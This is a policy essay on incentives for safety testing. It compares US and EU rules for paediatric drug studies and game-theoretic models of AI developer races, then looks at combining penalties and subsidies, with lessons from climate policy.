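Congress added a reward in 1997. The FDA sends a company a written request that describes the studies it wants. If the company completes them as described, the FDA extends the drug's existing protection from generic competition by six months. The extension covers every product with the same active ingredient, including versions for adults.

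The company gets the six months even if the drug turns out to be useless or dangerous in children. This is sensible, because doctors need to know that too. It also weakens the usual reason for avoiding a test, since the company still gets the reward even though a bad result may lose it some sales to children.

In 1998 the FDA went further and issued a rule requiring companies to study many new drugs in children. Opponents persuaded a court to strike it down, so Congress wrote the rule's main features into the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. Congress made both the reward and the mandate permanent in 2012.

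### What the reward produced

Companies responded quickly. By October 2011 the FDA had issued more than 340 written requests, nearly half of them in the programme's first two years. Vitiello counts more than 300 studies and 148 label changes by May 2008.

Sinha and colleagues (2018) examined 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. Companies ran 141 trials with 20,240 children at a total cost of $4.9 billion, according to *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018). The trials led to wider approved uses for 29 drugs, new uses for three and new safety information for 16.

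The trials cost a median of $36.4 million per drug. According to a summary in *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* (Veldman, Richter and colleagues, 2022), the median net return was $176 million for the 48 drugs with financial data. The typical company made a net $6.80 for every dollar it spent on the trials. Patients and insurers paid for this by buying the brand-name drug for another six months. The campaign group KEI (2023) describes the reward as an off-budget way to fund studies. Politicians can easily accept the cost because it never appears in the government's budget.

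Returns vary widely around the median. An earlier study of nine drugs, which Vitiello summarises, found that one company lost about two-thirds of what it had spent, while another made a net return of 74 times its costs.

### Why the reward misses its target

These differences arise because the reward's value depends on the drug's sales. Suppose generic copies would take 55% of a drug's sales in their first six months on the market. The table shows what the extension would be worth under that assumption for three hypothetical drugs that each need a $20 million study.

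| Drug | Yearly sales | Extra revenue from six more months |
|---|---|---|
| Best-seller | $2 billion | $550 million |
| Minor drug | $40 million | $11 million |
| Old drug that already has generic competitors | $40 million | $0 |

The maker of the best-seller would have done the study for $25 million. The other two companies won't do it at all. The number of children who take each drug makes almost no difference, because most of the money comes from adults.

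A shorter extension wouldn't solve the problem. Three months would still be worth $275 million to the best-seller's maker, but would give companies with minor drugs even less reason to take part. Congress could instead pay each company a fixed multiple of what its study cost, but companies would then have a reason to inflate their costs. Sinha and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider paying for the studies directly.

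Newborns have gained little from the reward, partly because many of the drugs doctors give them are old. Of more than 350 label changes between 1998 and 2010, only 23 included information from studies of newborns.

Since 2002 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has had a programme to fill this gap. The FDA first asks the makers of an old drug to study it, and if they refuse, as they often do, the NIH can pay for the study. It has funded trials of lithium for children with bipolar disorder, for example. The programme led to new labels for three drugs between 2002 and 2016 and seven more in the next five years, according to FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in December 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025) set aside $25 million a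 year for this work, less than the median company in Sinha's sample spent on a single drug.

### Cancer drugs and a publicly supported network

Companies don't always run the trials that earn them the reward. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, studied four cancer drugs for which companies had hired the Children's Oncology Group. This non-profit network, which receives money from the US National Cancer Institute, ran nine of the 12 trials.

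The trials cost the companies an average of $39 million per drug, and the extra six months brought in an average of $309 million. The revenue was $42 million for eribulin and $741 million for ruxolitinib. Only one of the four drugs, dasatinib, won approval for use in children.

These are estimates of revenue, not profit, and the sample is only four drugs, all from companies that used the network. But those companies kept most of the gain while depending on researchers and hospitals that public money had helped to organise. Sarpatwari and colleagues suggest that companies could put part of the gain back into research on children.

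All four companies earned the reward between 11 and 13 years after their drugs first went on sale. The extra six months start only when the existing protection ends, so a company gains nothing by finishing the trials early. It may even save money by waiting, because it can invest the money for the trials elsewhere until then. Meanwhile, doctors have to treat children without the results.

### What the mandate produced

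The mandate applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient or for certain changes to an existing drug, such as a new use. The FDA can waive it if, for example, the illness doesn't occur in children. Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt. The FDA often lets a company finish its studies in children after the drug goes on sale, so that adults don't have to wait for the drug.

Many of these studies are late. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed new drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2023. Of the 222 required studies due by the end of 2024, companies finished 24.3% by the original deadline and 55% in total. Under the original deadlines, companies should have completed 92% of studies within ten years of a drug's approval, but they completed 59.5%.

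The FDA itself postponed many of the deadlines. It gave more than half of the 222 studies extra time, 2.9 years on average, and granted about 70% of the extension requests it decided between 2015 and mid-2020.

Some delays are hard to avoid, since a company can't force families to join a trial. Companies completed 71% of the studies that mainly measured how the body handles a drug, but only 47% of those that tested whether it works, which usually take longer. The FDA publishes only vague reasons for delays, such as "additional time required to prepare the study report", so outsiders can't tell whether a trial is late because it is difficult or because the company isn't trying.

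Bad news also took longer to reach doctors. When a study supported a drug's use in children, the new approval appeared on the label an average of 5.7 years after the drug went on sale, compared with 8.3 years for findings that a drug was unsafe or didn't work in children. The second figure comes from only seven drugs, but it is consistent with companies having less reason to hurry when the news will reduce their sales.

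### Letters instead of fines

Until 2026, companies risked little by missing a deadline. The FDA could send a letter of complaint, but only after the final deadline had passed, even if it had known for years that a study was behind schedule. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, found 65 delayed studies among the 137 that the FDA had required for drugs approved between 2015 and 2019. The agency sent letters about nine of them. Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter.

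The law did not allow fines. The FDA could ask a court to stop sales or seize the drug, as FDA Law Blog's *The Dark Side of PREA* (2026) explains, but either step would have taken a useful medicine away from adults. Companies had good reason to doubt that the agency would take either, so the expected penalty was close to zero.

Congress changed this in February 2026. Under the version in the Congressional Record, the FDA can fine a company only if the company showed "a lack of due diligence", and the agency must first send a letter and allow 45 days for a reply. Fines apply only to failures from August 2026 onward, 180 days after the law took effect. It is too early to see results.

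The fines may also be too small. The law applies the existing fines for adult studies to children's studies, with a maximum of $10 million before adjustment for inflation. A company facing $36 million in trial costs could find it cheaper to pay the fine, though it might still worry about its relationship with the agency that approves its other drugs. Fines have not ended delays in other studies either. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many of the studies companies owe the FDA after approval, including studies of adults, are behind schedule or overdue.

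### Europe's order with a reward attached

The European Union has combined an order with a reward since 2007. Before applying to sell a new medicine, a company must agree with the European Medicines Agency on a plan for studying the medicine in children, unless the agency grants a waiver. Once the company completes the plan, it can get six more months of patent protection, or two more years of market exclusivity for a rare-disease drug.

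European studies have been late too. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* (Hwang, Tomasi and Bourgeois, 2018) examined 326 required trials for medicines approved between 2010 and 2014. By November 2017 companies had completed 38% of the trials and postponed half of them, by a median of 2.2 years. They had also made 60 trials smaller than planned, which makes a trial easier to finish but usually less informative.

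The most striking difference was between trials due before the medicine's approval and trials due afterwards:

| When the trial was due | Trials required | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | 79 | 86% |
| After approval | 247 | 23% |

An obvious explanation is that a company in a hurry to start selling a medicine will finish a trial that is required first. Once the medicine is on sale, the regulator can no longer use its best threat, which is to delay the sale. The reward doesn't replace that threat because, as in the United States, it arrives at the end of the patent.

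But the table exaggerates the effect of the deadline. Some of the later trials weren't due yet when the study ended, and companies probably scheduled the easier ones first. Hwang and colleagues still found a large gap after adjusting for the type of trial and the field of medicine, but those adjustments don't fully correct either problem.

The EU has rewritten its medicines law and merged the rules on children into it. The new law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028. In *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), EPTRI, a European network of researchers on medicines for children, welcomes more flexible study plans and lower fees but calls for public funding for research on children.

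### Which worked better?

The American mandate has led to more label changes than the reward. Of 768 products whose labels gained information about children between 2002 and 2019, 63% did so because of the mandate, 21% because of the reward and 16% because of both, according to *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients*.

This doesn't show that orders work better than rewards, because the two programmes cover different drugs. The mandate applies to new products when they come up for approval, and only to the uses the company wants approved. If a drug for an adult illness might also help children with a different illness, the FDA can request a study but can't order one. The reward is also available for drugs that were on sale long before the mandate existed, as long as they still have some protection from competition.

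The reward's record looks better than the mandate's partly because companies choose whether to take part. They propose about 80% of the written requests themselves. Between 2015 and 2020 they accepted 92 of the 96 requests the FDA issued, but a company that expected a study to be difficult or unprofitable could choose not to propose it. The mandate also covers studies that companies would rather avoid, so a lower completion rate is to be expected.

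The same study often counts towards both programmes. A company that must do a study can ask the FDA to include it in a written request and collect the extra six months. The company is then rewarded for work that the law already required, though the reward may also persuade it to add studies that the mandate doesn't cover, or to finish the required ones.

Researchers also cannot learn much by comparing the years before and after each law. The reward took effect in July 1998 and the FDA's first mandate in April 1999, so the reward operated alone for only nine months. The rush of requests in the first two years is good evidence that companies wanted the reward, but some companies may also have expected the mandate.

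The evidence suggests that each programme covered drugs the other would have missed. Neither did much to get old drugs tested, and the government had to pay for those tests.

### What carries over to AI

The FDA's written requests can state the number and ages of the children a company must study, the doses it must test, and what it must measure. Some early studies were still too small or tested the wrong doses, and the FDA learned to write stricter requests over time. An AI regulator could write similar requests for tests of known dangers, but not for open-ended research on problems such as hidden misalignment. The history of children's medicines offers little guidance on how to reward that kind of research.

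Giving the reward even when results are bad would suit AI testing well. A government could reward a developer for completing a specified test and publishing the result, whatever it was. The developer would then have less reason to choose a weak test. It might still fear lawsuits or an expensive delay if the test revealed a danger, so the reward would have to be large enough to outweigh both.

The reward itself would be harder to adapt to AI. Six months without generic competition is valuable because a drug's price usually falls sharply when copies arrive. AI developers mostly face competition from different models rather than exact copies of their own, and their models rarely stay ahead long enough for a patent's expiry to matter. A government would need to offer something else, such as money or a preference in public contracts. If it tied the reward to sales, the largest developers would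 again receive far more than a start-up for the same test.

AI regulators also lack the power that comes from approving a product. A drug company can't legally sell an unapproved drug, but none of the four main AI mandates requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. A duty to test before release gives a developer some reason to finish testing on time, but a developer willing to risk a fine can release the model anyway.

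Timing matters even more for AI. A medicine may stay in use for decades, so a study that arrives eight years late still helps the next generation of children. But AI developers often replace a model within a year or two. If a regulator let them finish safety tests after release, with extensions like those the FDA grants, many results would arrive after people had stopped using the models.

The Children's Oncology Group may be the easiest part of the system to copy. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, just as few can run a good trial of a cancer drug in children. A public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could test models for many developers and charge each one for the tests of its own model, as the group does with drug companies. What the testers learned from one model would improve their tests of the next.

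## Penalties and rewards when developers race each other

An AI developer that stops to test its model may lose the market to a rival that doesn't. Safety work takes time as well as money, and in a race like this the delay can cost the developer far more than the work itself.

Suppose two developers have an equal chance of winning a market worth $10 billion. One of them is considering a $10 million test that would delay its model by three months and reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. The delay would cost it $1 billion on average, a hundred times the price of the test. A tax credit that covered the full cost of the test would hardly affect its decision. If the authorities had a 20% chance of punishing it for skipping the test, the fine would have to be more than $5 billion to make testing the cheaper choice.

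A rule that binds both developers removes most of this cost. Each releases its model three months later and keeps its 50% chance of winning. The fine must still be large, because a developer that skipped the test while its rival obeyed would gain a head start worth $1 billion.

### A model of safe and unsafe play

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either plays safe, which costs a little and moves it forward one step, or plays unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. The first to complete a set number of steps wins a prize, and the two share it if they tie. A developer that ignores safety throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

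The prize is so large that the cost of safety and the income earned during the race hardly matter. The table below shows a developer's average earnings per round when unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast as safe play, the risk of disaster is 50%, and the prize is worth 100 points for each round of a safe race.

| Developer's choice | If its rival plays safe | If its rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
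| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 75 | 37.5 |

Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 points each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one needs only two-thirds as long and wins the whole prize, which is worth 150 points a round, but it has only a 50% chance of keeping its winnings. Two unsafe developers share those 150 points, and each has a 50% chance of keeping its share.

Both developers would be better off if both played safe, but each earns more by playing unsafe, whatever the other does.

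To find out when this conflict arises, Han and colleagues compared the two outcomes for any speed and risk. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if:

1/2 > (1 − *p*) × *s*/2, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*

They then asked which choice would spread in a large population of developers that copy whoever is doing well. Safe play spreads if it earns more on average against rivals of whom half are safe and half unsafe:

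1/2 + 0 > (1 − *p*) × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *s*/2, which means *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When *s* is 1.5, these limits are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers play unsafe and are better off for it. Above 78%, the danger is so great that they play safe without any law. Between the two limits, they play unsafe even though they would all be better off playing safe.

In the upper part of this range, mistrust is enough to cause the problem. At a risk of 70%, a developer whose rival plays safe earns 50 points by playing safe and 45 by playing unsafe, so it would play safe if it could be sure its rival would too. Some developers describe their position this way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such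 a deal would be very hard to enforce.

The range of risks at which the conflict arises depends on how much faster a developer can go by neglecting safety, which nobody has measured. The range would be 9% to 70% if neglecting safety made a developer 10% faster, and 50% to 83% if it made the developer twice as fast.

The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, so what is best for "society" is simply what is best for the developers. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If each disaster harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer, the lower limit would fall from 33% to 17%, and for a catastrophe it would be close to zero.

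### Penalties and rewards from rivals

Han and colleagues let the developers punish and reward each other. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Suppose a penalty slows both sides by 0.75 steps a round. The unsafe developer drops from 1.5 steps to 0.75, and the safe developer punishing it drops from 1 to 0.25. The unsafe developer still wins the race but takes twice as long. Safe developers that punish prevail over unsafe ones when the risk is above about 67%, while those that don't punish prevail only when it is above 78%.

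A penalty harsh enough to stop both developers works even better. Neither can win the race, so an unsafe developer gains nothing from meeting one that punishes. Developers that punish then prevail whenever the risk is above 33%, which covers the whole range where safety is better for everyone.

A reward works only if it speeds up the rival by more than it slows the giver. Even then, developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so givers stay rare, although they can help safe development spread. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, penalties reduce unsafe development at least as well as rewards do, except when a reward slows the giver a lot and speeds up the rival by much more.

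Penalties can also do harm when the risk is low. At a risk of 10%, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 points each, compared with 50 if both play safe. If a penalty slows an unsafe developer by one step and the punisher by only a tenth of a step, the punisher wins the race, moving 0.9 steps a round to the unsafe developer's 0.5. Unsafe play then disappears, even though everyone was better off with it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards don't cause it in their model, because rewarded safe developers still lose to unsafe ones.

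They conclude that rewards are safer when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties are stronger when the danger is clearly high. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is a failed company, but if it is a catastrophe for other people, punishing too little is a more serious mistake than punishing too much, so uncertainty is a weaker reason to prefer rewards.

The results also don't carry over directly to government action. A regulator isn't in the race, so it can punish a developer without slowing any safe developer. In the model, penalties that slow the punisher only a little are the best at reducing unsafe play and the most likely to over-regulate. Governments can also pay for rewards out of taxes, so safe developers don't have to slow down to provide them.

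But a government fine has to be large compared with the prize. Han and colleagues found that their results hardly changed if unsafe developers were sometimes caught and lost a round's earnings. In their main example, developers compete for an income of 4 points a round, while the prize is worth 100.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

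In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, or the two split them if they were level. The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

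Participants often played unsafe in all three groups. In the 90% group this was usually a bad idea for both players. In a game of average length, two players who were always unsafe would keep about 7 units each, while two who were always safe would earn 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment, and neither came true. Participants played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured earlier with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played. The first result is hard to reconcile with the earlier model, which predicts that players choose risk at 60% and safety at 90%.

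The researchers added the 10% group later, and its participants behaved differently from the others. The regression estimates suggest that they took more risks, although a caption in the paper states the opposite.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. A participant's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so.

Players who fell behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis does not account for participants' first-round play. The pattern also disappears when the participant's own last move was unsafe.

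In the model of competing states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind sometimes avoids a risky technology until it has caught up, so theory doesn't always predict that stragglers will be reckless.

The experiment had no penalties or rewards, and a player's disaster couldn't hurt anyone else. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk comes from competition itself. But if developers copy each other as these players did, a penalty that prevents one unsafe release may prevent others too.

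### Subsidies in a race

A government could make safety cheaper for developers by subsidising compute. Jensen, with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, modelled developers that divide their compute between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. The model has two equations:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^*β*

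safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Here safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as models improve. If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the race safer only if *α* is greater than *θ* × *β*.

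Suppose a developer has a 75% chance of avoiding disaster, and *α* and *β* are both 0.5. If it doubles its compute for both purposes and *θ* is 0.5, the chance rises to 78%. If *θ* is 2, the chance falls to 68%, because the better model is so much harder to make safe.

Whether cheap compute helps or harms therefore depends largely on *θ*, which nobody has measured for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that as models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates, but that is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

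Subsidising only one developer can backfire, because its rivals may neglect safety to keep up. If the prize for winning the race has a fixed size, a huge subsidy avoids this by putting the developer so far ahead that the others can't compete, which leaves it free to spend on safety. But if the developer could earn more with an even better model, it would still have a reason to hurry. A subsidy that large would also create a near-monopoly.

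If safety gets much harder as performance improves, a moderate subsidy is usually better spent on the leader than on a straggler. If it gets harder still, subsidising nobody is the safest choice in the paper's example. Helping a more careful developer isn't reliably better either, since a reckless rival may respond by taking more risks. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of input values, but did not prove them mathematically.

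The number of developers may matter too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that giving every company more resources always speeds up the arrival of human-level AI, but that whether this raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how many companies are competing. Tsoy's finding that subsidies improve safety comes from a market with a single developer, where there is no race.

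### Paying only for certified safety

Jensen's summary of the compute study, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone isn't a promising way to improve safety. It suggests giving discounts only to developers that pass a safety audit.

A follow-up with Trager and Emery-Xu compares three policies: subsidies that developers can spend only on safety, subsidies for developers that meet a certified level of safety, and penalties for those that don't. According to *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, all three work better than general compute subsidies. The penalties and the subsidies for certified safety can be much more effective than the subsidies reserved for safety, both in the safety they produce and in what they cost.

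A developer can take money for safety research, including the proposed tax credits, and still build a riskier model. A certified subsidy, by contrast, pays out only if the developer will be safe enough after receiving it. A good record is not enough, because the developer might become less careful once it had the money.

The earlier table shows why developers in a race might welcome penalties. With a 40-point penalty for unsafe play, each developer would do better by playing safe, whatever its rival did. Both would then earn 50 points instead of 37.5, and neither would incur the penalty. A 40-point reward for safe play would create the same incentive, but it would cost taxpayers 80 points a round.

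If auditors can't judge safety, however, certified subsidies go to whoever is best at passing the audit. They then work like general subsidies, which can make a race more dangerous.

### When cheaper safety leads to more speed

A breakthrough in safety research may also do less good in a race than outside one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a new method halves the risk from any given model. The developer could release the same model with a 5% risk, or build a more powerful one with a 10% risk and have a better chance of beating its rivals.

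Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager and colleagues in which competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a breakthrough, even if every developer uses it. Economists call this kind of offsetting risk compensation.

This doesn't happen if developers are already going as fast as they practically can. They can't turn the improvement into more speed, so the risk falls. A small breakthrough may therefore help more in an industry that doesn't care about safety than in one that has been holding back, but only if it doesn't also help researchers find new ways to make models more capable.

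Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates a smaller effect. Gan models three developers racing from AI that can automate programming to AI that is better than the best human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if each month of safety research teaches the developers more.

| Increase in what safety research achieves | Risk if developers kept the same speed | Risk after they speed up |
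|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 25% | 63% | 66% |
| 50% | 51% | 59% |
| 100% | 32% | 44% |

The developers undo between a quarter and a third of the improvement by going faster. Safety research is still well worth having, but a government that ignored the race would overestimate the benefit.

Slowing down has a similar problem if only one developer does it. Gan finds that if one of the three almost stopped its capability research, the others would slow only partly, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. The same limit for all three would cut the risk to 6% but stretch the 18 months to almost six years. A common rule that delayed them by no more than a year would cut the risk to 47%.

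Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In the model, such audits can reduce risk by getting developers to do more safety work, but they don't slow the race. If every developer spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the modeled risk would fall to 54%.

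These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the developers in the model would spend half their compute on capability research. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to a developer, or how much danger a month of safety research removes.

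*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which faster safety research could slow the race. It assumes that disaster is possible only when the leading developer gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Developers can race, or they can keep pace with safety research and avoid the danger. Keeping pace means giving up half their progress if safety research moves at half their top speed, but only a tenth if it moves at 90% of that speed.

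In one version of the model, each unit of a developer's own progress multiplies its profits by about 7.4, and each unit of its rival's progress divides them by about 2.7. In this example, the rate of disaster is 0.3 whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If safety research moves at half speed, developers can't sustain a steady pace and racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither gains by slowing down alone. At 90% speed, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

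In Gan's model, developers choose a fixed share of compute for research, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* they watch each other and respond. A developer that keeps pace can threaten to race if its rival speeds up. This also makes secrecy dangerous, because the longer a developer can hide its best models, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone reacts, and the harder it is for either side to hold back.

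## Using several instruments together

A ban on causing harm gives a developer little reason to do research that makes its rivals' models safer. A grant can get that research done but gives nobody a reason to use the results. This is why economists who study pollution usually recommend two instruments, one to reduce the harm and one to support the research.

*A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) argues that clean technology is "doubly underprovided by markets" because pollution harms outsiders and rivals can copy inventions. AI safety work has the same two problems.

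A tax on pollution makes a cleaner process more valuable, because other companies will want it. Its inventor still collects only part of that value, so a subsidy has to make up some of the difference. Jaffe and colleagues consider the tax or limit on pollution more important than the subsidy. They warn that subsidies are an expensive substitute, since a subsidy for clean equipment goes partly to people who would have bought it anyway and doesn't discourage anyone from running dirty equipment. But they think subsidies can be worthwhile if a government refuses to tax pollution. An article in Grist cites several studies in which a carbon price combined with research support cost less than either alone.

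### The $10 million study under a ban and a grant

The $10 million study brings the developer $4 million and everyone else $50 million. Suppose everyone else gets the $50 million only if developers use the new detection method. There are four developers, and using the method costs each of them $500,000. As in the earlier example, the fine for causing harm is $100 million, and the method lowers a developer's chance of paying it from 3% to 2%, which saves the developer $1 million on average.

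| Law | Developer's net result from the study | Do developers use the method? | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | –$5.5 million, so it skips the study | There is no method to use | $0 |
| $6 million grant alone | $0, so it is just willing to do the study | No, because using it costs $500,000 and saves them nothing | –$6 million |
| Ban and $6 million grant | +$0.5 million | Yes, because using it costs $500,000 and saves $1 million | +$42 million |

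The grant alone leaves society worse off, because it pays for a method that nobody uses. This would change if customers demanded the method or developers adopted it out of conviction.

A larger fine might not replace the grant. With a $650 million fine, the developer would break even on the study without a grant. But it would earn $6 million by waiting for a rival to do the study and then copying the method, so all four developers might wait. A careful developer that used the method would also still have a 2% chance of paying the fine, which would cost it $13 million on average instead of $2 million and might drive it out of the market.

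### Steering research with a temporary subsidy

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about climate change with a model of the whole economy. Scientists in the model choose whether to improve clean technology, such as solar power, or dirty technology, such as coal power. Each success improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so a success is worth more in the field that is already ahead. That field usually has the larger market too.

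If research is equally difficult in both fields, the model's comparison of profits comes down to roughly:

clean research profit ÷ dirty research profit = (clean technology ÷ dirty technology)^((1 − *α*) × (*ε* − 1))

*ε* measures how easily buyers can switch between clean and dirty energy, and *α* is the share of income spent on machines. In one of the paper's cases, *ε* is 3 and *α* is one-third, so the exponent is 4/3. If clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research. All scientists therefore work on dirty technology, its lead grows, and the model ends in environmental disaster.

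A subsidy that multiplied the profits of clean research by a little more than 2.5 would get the scientists to switch to it. If clean technology then improved by 2% a year, it would catch up in about 35 years. After that the government could stop paying, because each field builds on its own past discoveries and clean research would by then be more profitable.

The subsidy doesn't reduce today's pollution, so the best policy in the model also includes a carbon tax. A tax alone could also redirect the scientists, but it would usually have to be higher than today's pollution justifies, and people would give up more consumption than necessary. In one calculation, the tax has to start 40 times as high without the subsidy.

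That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it comes from a case where clean energy replaces fossil fuels so easily that only a very low tax is needed alongside a subsidy. Acting late typically does more harm than relying on a tax alone. In one version of the model, waiting ten years is as harmful as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption, partly because dirty technology gets further ahead of clean technology during the delay.

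There is some evidence that research works this way. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion and colleagues, examines car industry patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher tax-inclusive fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies with a history of clean inventions also tended to patent more of them.

### Why the model may fit AI less well

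Coal and solar technology can be improved largely independently of each other, but AI safety and capability research are much harder to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, contributes to both.

This affects how long a subsidy has to last. Suppose safety starts half as advanced as capability, and subsidised research improves it by 2% a year. If the same research also improves capability by 1% a year, safety takes about 70 years to catch up instead of 35. If it improves both by 2%, safety never catches up. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their results hold even if the fields exchange some ideas, provided clean technology can eventually advance on its own.

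Clean energy also replaces dirty energy, whereas most safety work makes an existing kind of model less dangerous, much as a scrubber makes a power plant less polluting. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which research can only make existing machines more productive or less polluting. The best policy still generally combines a tax with a research subsidy, but the subsidy has to be permanent, and it slows economic growth by taking scientists away from making machines more productive.

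Some AI research, like solar panel research, could lead to a product that customers want. If LawZero's Scientist AI became good enough for customers to choose it over other models, developers would have a commercial reason to keep improving it. A better test for hidden misalignment would probably never have that kind of market. The climate model leaves out research with no private buyer, such as ways to remove pollution from the whole atmosphere, because no company in the model would do that research without help.

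A large subsidy may also buy less research than expected. Jaffe and colleagues warn that when trained scientists are scarce, some of the money goes into higher wages. If a government doubled spending on alignment research while the number of qualified people rose by only a quarter, much of the increase could end up in salaries. Higher pay would attract some people from capability research, which might be useful in itself, but training new scientists takes years. Jaffe and colleagues therefore suggest funding education alongside research.

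### What happened when countries combined climate policies

Governments have combined instruments before, as with CFCs and sulphur dioxide. The largest comparison of such combinations comes from climate policy.

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) used a database of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced or tightened between 1998 and 2022. The study started with emissions, whereas most start with a policy and measure its effect. A computer program searched four sectors (buildings, electricity, industry and transport) for sudden, lasting falls in emissions that population, economic growth, weather and national trends couldn't explain. It compared each country with others at a similar level of development and had no information about when policies began.

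The program found 69 large falls, averaging 19%. The researchers then looked for policies introduced within about two years of each fall and found at least one for 63 of them. About 70% of those 63 coincided with two or more policies.

Emissions from buildings fell by about 32% on average when a ban or phase-out of fossil-fuel heating was combined with other policies, compared with 13% when it was the only policy. Taxes were the main exception, often working as well alone as in combination.

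Results for subsidies depended on where governments used them. In the electricity sectors of richer countries, the study found that a third of the large falls coincided with regulation alone and none with subsidies alone. In those of developing countries, two-thirds coincided with subsidies alone and the rest with regulation alone. But the study found only ten large falls in electricity across all 41 countries, so one or two more cases could easily change these shares.

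Britain successfully combined several instruments to cut emissions from electricity. In 2013 it set a minimum carbon price for power companies. It also tightened air pollution standards, subsidised renewable energy and announced that it would phase out coal plants. Electricity emissions then fell sharply in 2015 and again in 2016. INET Oxford's *Background*, a summary from an institute involved in the research, estimates that emissions would have been about 44% higher without these policies.

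### Objections to the climate study

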